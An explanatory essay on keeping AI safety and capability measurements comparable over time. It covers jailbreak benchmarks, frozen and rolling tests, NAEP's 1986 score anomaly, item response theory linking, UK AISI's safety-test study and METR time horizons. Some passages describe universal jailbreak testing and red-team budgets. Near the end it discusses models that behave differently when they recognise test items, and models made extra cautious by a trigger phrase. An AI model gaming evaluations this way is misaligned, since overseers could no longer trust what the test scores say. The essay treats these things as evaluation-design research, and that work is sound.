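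These figures probably make the models look safer than they are. The automated grader missed 23.6% of the replies that people judged to be real successes, and wrongly counted 2.3% of the others as successes. If those error rates applied to every attack, an attack that scored 75% would have worked on about 98% of requests. Version 1.0 also leaves out attacks that adjust to the model's answers. And because the measure is in dollars, it can fall when a developer cuts its prices, even if the safeguards haven't changed.

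The fixed attacks let FAR.AI compare two releases from the same company. In biology, ten of the attacks were universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.3 and none were against Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four areas. The harness wasn't completely frozen, because the limit on reply length rose from 8,192 tokens to 30,000 between the two tests. Timm and colleagues found, though, that the lower limit may have cut off fewer than 0.1% of replies.

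FAR.AI adds models as developers release them and plans to revise the attacks as techniques advance. It has also shown developers an uncensored version of its report so they can fix the weaknesses. That is responsible, but a better score on version 1.0 next year could mean that a developer blocked these attacks and few others.

The newest of the three is the Safety Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes its five parts. Four come from public evaluations, and the company built the fifth to check whether models still refuse harmful requests under common attacks. The final score averages the refusal rate on harmful requests and the answer rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. Outsiders can examine the public parts, which are familiar tests, but models may have trained on them.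 Later versions will include more sophisticated attacks and harms that require more judgement.

Such an index can stay level while refusals improve on the ordinary requests and weaken under attack, so readers need the separate results as well as the total. They also need to know the version, because an index's contents can change quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which covers the company's separate index of general ability, lists nine current evaluations and fourteen "legacy" ones, including earlier versions of several current tests.

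### The reply in favour of freezing

A test that keeps changing can't show whether safety has improved. When the security company CalypsoAI refreshed the attack prompts behind its leaderboard, the average score fell by 12.5% across the models it tested. The models can't all have become less safe at that moment, so most of the fall presumably came from the new prompts, but someone who saw only the two averages could have attributed it to the models.

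Whoever updates a test can also choose changes that raise a model's score. Suppose a model fails to refuse 25 of 500 requests. The developer retires ten of those 25 as outdated and replaces them with ten typical requests, of which the model refuses 95%. The expected score rises from 95% to 96.9%, and the developer may have a plausible reason for each replacement. An evaluator can prevent this by setting the rule for retiring items before seeing results, for example by replacing every item after two years.

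Developers had even more freedom before anyone offered a common test. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) noted that developers reported results on narrow sets of benchmarks they chose themselves. Researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but only 12 had been used on leading models by March 2024. Kaiyom and colleagues responded by running 24 models on the same five benchmarks.

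Keeping a test up to date also takes money and time. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to examine a model before its release, and that larger tests are becoming too expensive. An evaluator can run a frozen test in a few days but probably can't build and check a new one in that time. A hurried replacement could seem more relevant but still measure the threat badly.

The objection to freezing is therefore a good reason to supplement a frozen test, but a weak reason to drop it. An evaluator can use the frozen test to check whether a model handles familiar threats better than its predecessor, and a new test to decide whether to release it. Running the new test on both models also lets the evaluator compare them on current threats. If the old model is no longer available, statistical linking can sometimes relate scores on the two tests.

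### Freezing the procedure

Evaluators can also standardise how they search for weaknesses while letting the attacks change. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict the consequences of actions, recommends that tests with adaptive attackers specify the defence's configuration, the model version, the query limit and what the attacker can observe. OpenAI likewise recommends testing safeguards against the strongest credible attack within a defined budget, and warns that too large a budget can make a problem look worse than it is.

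For the refusal example, the procedure could be to give each of three experienced testers 40 hours, 10,000 queries, a description of the filters and any AI tools on public sale. They succeed if they find one method that works on at least 75% of a new set of requests. The testers can use techniques that nobody knew last year, so the test stays relevant. It is also harder to overfit, because a developer that blocks every method found this year will face different ones next year.

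According to the technology news site DIGIT, the time UK AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Even so, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

Such an increase is more convincing the more times the testers repeated the search. Suppose the time to find a jailbreak varies like the waiting time for a random event, as it might if testers try one idea after another until something works. If they searched each of two equally well-defended models once, the two times would differ by a factor of 40 or more in about one comparison in twenty. With five independent searches of each model, the average times would differ by a factor of four or more about as often.

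Attacker skill is the hardest part of a test to hold constant, because testers learn, teams change and the available tools improve. Suppose a team needed 10 minutes to break last year's model and needs 400 minutes to break this year's. If equally qualified testers who have never seen the old model can now break it in 5 minutes, the new model is 80 times as hard to break as the old one, not 40 times. Repeating the old test this way separates changes in the attackers from changes in the models, but it works only if the developer still runs the old model with its original filters.

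Searches by people are also expensive to repeat enough times to support a release decision. If each tester has a 20% chance of breaking the model in 40 hours, three testers have a 51% chance of all failing, in which case the model passes. Reducing the chance that every tester fails to below 5% would take 14 testers.

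## Comparing scores across versions of a test

Schools replaced outdated tests long before AI evaluators did, and one case shows how replacement can go wrong. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American students to measure how achievement changes over time. In 1986, its reading scores for 9- and 17-year-olds fell sharply from their 1984 levels. This was apparently the first abnormal result in NAEP's 18-year history, and it delayed the results by at least four months (Rothman, 1988, *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*).

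The fall was hard to believe because a country's reading ability rarely changes much in two years, and 13-year-olds had improved slightly. But the test had changed a good deal. *The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) describes how NAEP redefined the age groups and began testing all of them in spring instead of across the school year. Students also saw the 1984 reading questions in different booklets, alongside different material.

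Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They suspected the design changes but couldn't estimate their effect from the existing data. They had scores for the old students on the old test and the new students on the new test, but not for the new students on the old test. A panel of experts also blamed the design changes, but Rothman (1988), in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*, reports that one member, the Harvard reading specialist Jeanne Chall, thought the declines were real.

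In 1988, NAEP collected the missing data by giving the 1984 and 1986 versions to comparable groups of students. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990), in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*, concluded that most of the fall probably came from asking the old questions in a new context. They also found a slight real decline in 1986, followed by a recovery in 1988, so Chall was partly right. Rothman (1990), in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, quotes their advice: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." They also recommended using new items to measure long-range trends only after those items had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

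An AI evaluator can often avoid comparing scores across versions of a test by rerunning an older model on the new version or running the new model on the old version. When neither is possible, the evaluator needs linking, a set of statistical methods that place scores from two versions of a test on one scale.

### Linking through shared models

The simplest kind of linking uses models that can still run on both versions:

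1. Choose several models whose scores cover the range of interest.
2. Run each of them on both versions, with the same settings and as close together in time as possible.
3. Fit a formula that converts new scores into old ones.
4. Test the formula on a model that played no part in fitting it.
5. Convert the newest model's score, and report it as a converted score with its uncertainty.

Suppose model A scores 60% on the old version and 50% on the new one, and model B scores 80% and 75%. A 25-point difference on the new version corresponds to 20 points on the old one, so the conversion is

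old = 60 + (20/25) × (new − 50) = 20 + 0.8 × new.

Model C scores 85% on the new version, which converts to 88% on the old scale. If a withdrawn model scored 84% on the old version, C appears to be four points better, although no one has run both models on the same version.

This conclusion is much weaker than it looks. C scored higher than both A and B, so the conversion assumes that the line continues beyond the data. The line also implies that a model scoring zero on the new version would score 20% on the old one, which may not be true. Any two points fit a straight line, so checking whether the relationship is linear requires a third model tested on both versions. If that model scored 65% on the new version, the formula would predict 72% on the old one, and an actual score of 62% would be a clear warning that the line is wrong.

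Chance errors in A's and B's scores also affect C's converted score. If each version has 500 items and we treat the five scores as independent, the converted score has a standard error of about 3.7 points and a 95% interval from roughly 81% to 95%. The four-point lead over the withdrawn model could therefore easily be due to chance. Running C directly on the old version would have given a standard error of about 1.5 points.

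Using more models helps. Evaluators can then match the average and the spread of scores on the two versions:

old = mean_old + (SD_old / SD_new) × (new − mean_new),

where SD is the standard deviation of the shared models' scores. For A and B alone, this gives the same line as before. But even a precise formula assumes that the new model relates to the two versions in the same way as the others. If C's developer trained it mainly against the kinds of attack that the new version added, C could score 85% on the new version and only 80% on the old.

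### Linking through shared items

Evaluators can also link two versions through anchor items, which appear in both. The shared models are then unnecessary, as long as the evaluators kept the old models' results on each item. Item response theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists developed for human tests, provides the usual method. Its common two-parameter form gives the probability that model m passes item j as

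P = σ(aⱼ(θₘ − bⱼ)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here θₘ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the item's difficulty, and aⱼ is its discrimination, or how sharply the item separates models just below its difficulty from those just above it. On a refusal test, "ability" means the tendency to refuse harmful requests. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty passes that item half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it passes 73% of the time when aⱼ is 1 and 95% when aⱼ is 3.

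Only the difference between θ and b affects the result, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Statistical software usually sets it at the average ability of the models tested. If a later group of models refuses more, the same items will look easier relative to that group. Suppose three anchors had difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 when the evaluators fitted the old version, and −1.4, −0.4 and 0.6 when they fitted the new one. Adding 0.4 to every difficulty and ability from the new fit puts both versions on the old scale, assuming the anchors' discriminations stayed the same. The evaluators can then estimate how a new model would have scored on the old version by averaging its predicted pass rate over all n old items:

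(1/n) Σ σ(aⱼ(θ − bⱼ)).

The withdrawn models don't have to be run again, but the anchors have to mean the same thing in both versions. The NAEP case shows that keeping their wording isn't enough. For example, a harmful request that a user types into a chatbot becomes a different item if the new version puts it in an email that an agent reads.

### The UK AISI study

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) is the largest application of item response theory to safety tests so far. Its team of UK AISI and independent researchers collected results from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. The benchmarks cover harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and truthfulness.

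The fitted model lets an evaluator give each AI model different items and still place the results on one scale. The researchers used this for adaptive testing. After each reply, the procedure updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the item that would reveal most about it. The information in an item is

a²P(1 − P),

which is greatest when the model has an even chance of passing. About ten items chosen in this way were enough to estimate scores on three of the benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. The ten items also ranked the models in nearly the same order as the full benchmarks, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94, at 1% to 3% of the cost.

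Ten items are enough for frequent rough checks, but a release decision needs more precision. In another part of the study, a fixed 25-item test estimated scores on the truthfulness benchmark TruthfulQA with a typical error of about 5 points, more than the difference between the two chatbots in the refusal example. Choosing items rather than sampling them at random also helped less as tests grew. With 50 items, random selection estimated scores as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. High refusal rates also reduce precision, because an item that a model passes 95% of the time provides only about a fifth as much information as one it passes half the time, if both have the same discrimination.

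The method needs results from many models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half and used one half to pick the most discriminating items. In the other half, those items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on another. A statistical correction that pulls extreme estimates towards ordinary values raised these figures to 68% and 76%. A developer with results from ten of its own models would have far less data.

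The study also tested whether an evaluator can tell if a hosted model is still the one they tested before. Forty items were enough to tell apart 99.5% of the pairs among 134 models on at least one benchmark. To separate models of similar ability, the researchers compared replies item by item with saved results, and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models behind their interfaces.

Requests to the same model name, made two months apart, gave different results on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items. The researchers expected a difference of 2.0% from resampling, so they concluded that the served behaviour had changed. But the choice of baseline matters a great deal, because hosted models' results typically differed on 25% of TruthfulQA items across repeated collections. The grader was sensitive to small differences between replies. With a more stable grader on another benchmark, the figure was 2.8%.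 Before using this method to detect drift in a served system, an evaluator should measure how much that model's results vary under the grader being used.

### METR's time horizons

METR has had to extend a published series of scores while the models it measures improved quickly and some early models became unavailable. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI agent completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates the human time for each task, fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. This resembles item response theory with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. New tasks can be added to the scale without anchors because their difficulty is also measured in human time.

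The original suite, from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), had 170 tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced it with a suite of 228, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR retested only 14 of the 33 models, partly because some were no longer available and the oldest would have needed substantial changes to the agent software. The estimates for the models it lists on both suites changed as follows:

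| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Time horizon estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so progress looks faster on the new suite. Since 2023, the time horizon had doubled every 165 days on the old suite and every 131 days on the new one, though the two figures are based on slightly different sets of models.

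METR had changed its evaluation software at the same time, which could have caused some of the change. To check, it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software, but three models tested on the new tasks had nearly the same horizons with either. METR concluded that most of the change came from the tasks and from random variation. It also acknowledged that the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the new suite measures a slightly different quantity.

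METR had no new results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it combined their old estimates with the new estimates for later models. The combined trend from 2019 had a doubling time of about 196 days, the same as the old trend. The two trends share their three earliest points, so this agreement is less reassuring than it sounds.

Because the horizons span a wide range, we apply the earlier linking formula to their logarithms. For the seven models in the table, this gives a slope of about 1.27, so a tenfold difference on the old suite corresponds to roughly a 19-fold difference on the new one. A model with an old horizon of one minute would have a new horizon of about 20 seconds. If the three earliest models shifted in this way, their unconverted estimates are too high for the new scale, and the combined trend understates growth. But this conversion extrapolates well below the data and depends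 heavily on two versions of GPT-4, so it gives us reason to distrust combining the old and new estimates but is too unreliable to correct the trend.

Changes in the analysis also affect the series. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. METR keeps the original and current series on its website, with a dated list of changes, so readers can tell which estimate they are looking at.

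By then the suite was running out of difficult tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that the suite's measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure.

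The time a task takes people is a convenient common unit, but it tracks difficulty for AI unevenly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

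The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how the analysis treats human completion times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But an error in human times as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The check did not vary the choice of tasks, and the January change of suite shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about 21%, more than any of these variations did. METR (2026) had cautioned that reasonable ways of extending the suite could give quite different trends, since the population of tasks is not well defined. For example, all of METR's tasks are self-contained, while most human projects that last months involve other people.

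### Where links fail in safety tests

When METR joins its series, the main risk is that the tasks differ in kind. Safety tests have this problem too, and their anchors are also more likely to lose their meaning over time.

Anchor items have to stay in use, which gives them more opportunities to leak than items that evaluators retire after one version. Suppose twenty anchors leak and become 0.6 units easier for new models. The evaluators will attribute this to greater ability and add 0.6 units to every new model's result for the whole test. For items with a discrimination of 1, a model that would refuse 90% of requests then gets a converted refusal rate of 94%, enough to pass the threshold in the refusal example. The new items will also look harder than they are.

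If only a few anchors have leaked, they will have shifted more than the others, and evaluators can drop them. If all have leaked by about the same amount, comparing them with one another won't reveal the leak. Evaluators can reduce the risk by keeping anchors private and replacing some of them in each version, while keeping the rest to link the versions.

New threats cause a different kind of failure, because linking assumes that both versions measure the same trait. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one trait explained only 47% of the variation in model abilities across their eight benchmarks, while three explained 77%. The evidence for exactly three is mixed, but a single trait clearly does not fit the data. Models that refused more harmful requests on HarmBench also tended to refuse more harmless ones on OR-Bench-Hard, so their scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated.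 A formula linking those benchmarks would convert a better score on one into a worse score on the other. It might predict scores quite well, but the converted scores would not show how "safety" changed over time.

A change from chatbot requests to instructions hidden in web pages could be just as large. If the new version consists mainly of such instructions, evaluators should start a new series instead of converting its scores. METR's November update included some open-ended work that may also need separate treatment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the evaluations AI models designed useful, although the same models were improving rapidly on tasks with checkable answers.

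Links also fail when a model recognises the anchors as test items and behaves differently on them. The anchors then measure its behaviour under observation, while fresh items may better reflect its ordinary behaviour. Evaluators can estimate the model's ability separately from the anchors and from the fresh items. If the model seems much more likely to refuse on the anchors, they shouldn't use those anchors to convert its score, whether the cause is recognition, leakage or a difference in what the items measure.

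A related check uses item response theory to flag models that pass difficult items but fail easy ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on models told to be extremely cautious during a test. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models, the check caught 90% of runs in which a model was extra cautious only in its weakest category of harm, and 97% of those in which a trigger phrase made it cautious. When a model was cautious on every item, the check caught only 35%, because the replies looked like those of an ordinary strict model. With an added comparison to the model's past ability, it caught 94% to 97% of every kind of run. These figures come from only about 30 runs of each kind, and the models were following instructions. A model trained to evade the checks could be harder to catch.

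### Two series or one rolling test

NAEP's longer-term solution was to run two assessments. *NAEP 1994 Trends in Academic Progress* (Campbell, 1996) describes a long-term trend assessment that tracks achievement over time and a main assessment that covers more current educational goals. The two use different questions, and NAEP doesn't compare their results directly. About 31,000 students took part in the 1994 trend assessment.

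A safety team could do the same by keeping the 500 harmful requests as a trend test and writing a modern test for current threats. It would run both on every model at release, so it could compare a new model with an earlier one on either test without converting scores, even if the earlier model had been withdrawn. Suppose a new model scores 97% on the trend test, up from its predecessor's 95%, but 84% on the modern test, down from 90%. The new model is probably better at refusing familiar requests but worse at handling current threats.

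The alternative is a rolling test, in which evaluators replace perhaps a fifth of the items each year and link each version to the last. It costs less than two full tests and gives readers one continuous series, but its errors accumulate. If each link has an independent standard error of 1.5 points, a comparison across five links has a standard error of about 3.4 points from linking alone. If leaked anchors also add half a point at each link, the series rises by 2.5 points with no improvement in the models, even though each link could look acceptable by itself.

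A fixed trend test avoids these linking errors, but it still leaks and becomes too easy, so it eventually needs a successor. Following NAEP's rule about two consecutive assessments, the team can add the successor while the old trend test still works, run both on at least two rounds of models, and only then use the successor to measure the trend. Open-weight models are especially valuable as shared models because evaluators can keep them indefinitely and run them on each successor. But they tend to lag behind the best hosted models, so a link based on them alone would require the same kind of extrapolation as the one from A and B to C.

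Two series are the safer choice for most developers. A rolling test needs results from many models to calibrate its items, and it works best when the threat stays much the same and only the examples change. A public evaluator with results from a hundred models and thousands of private items might meet those conditions, but a company with ten past releases and 500 requests almost certainly doesn't.
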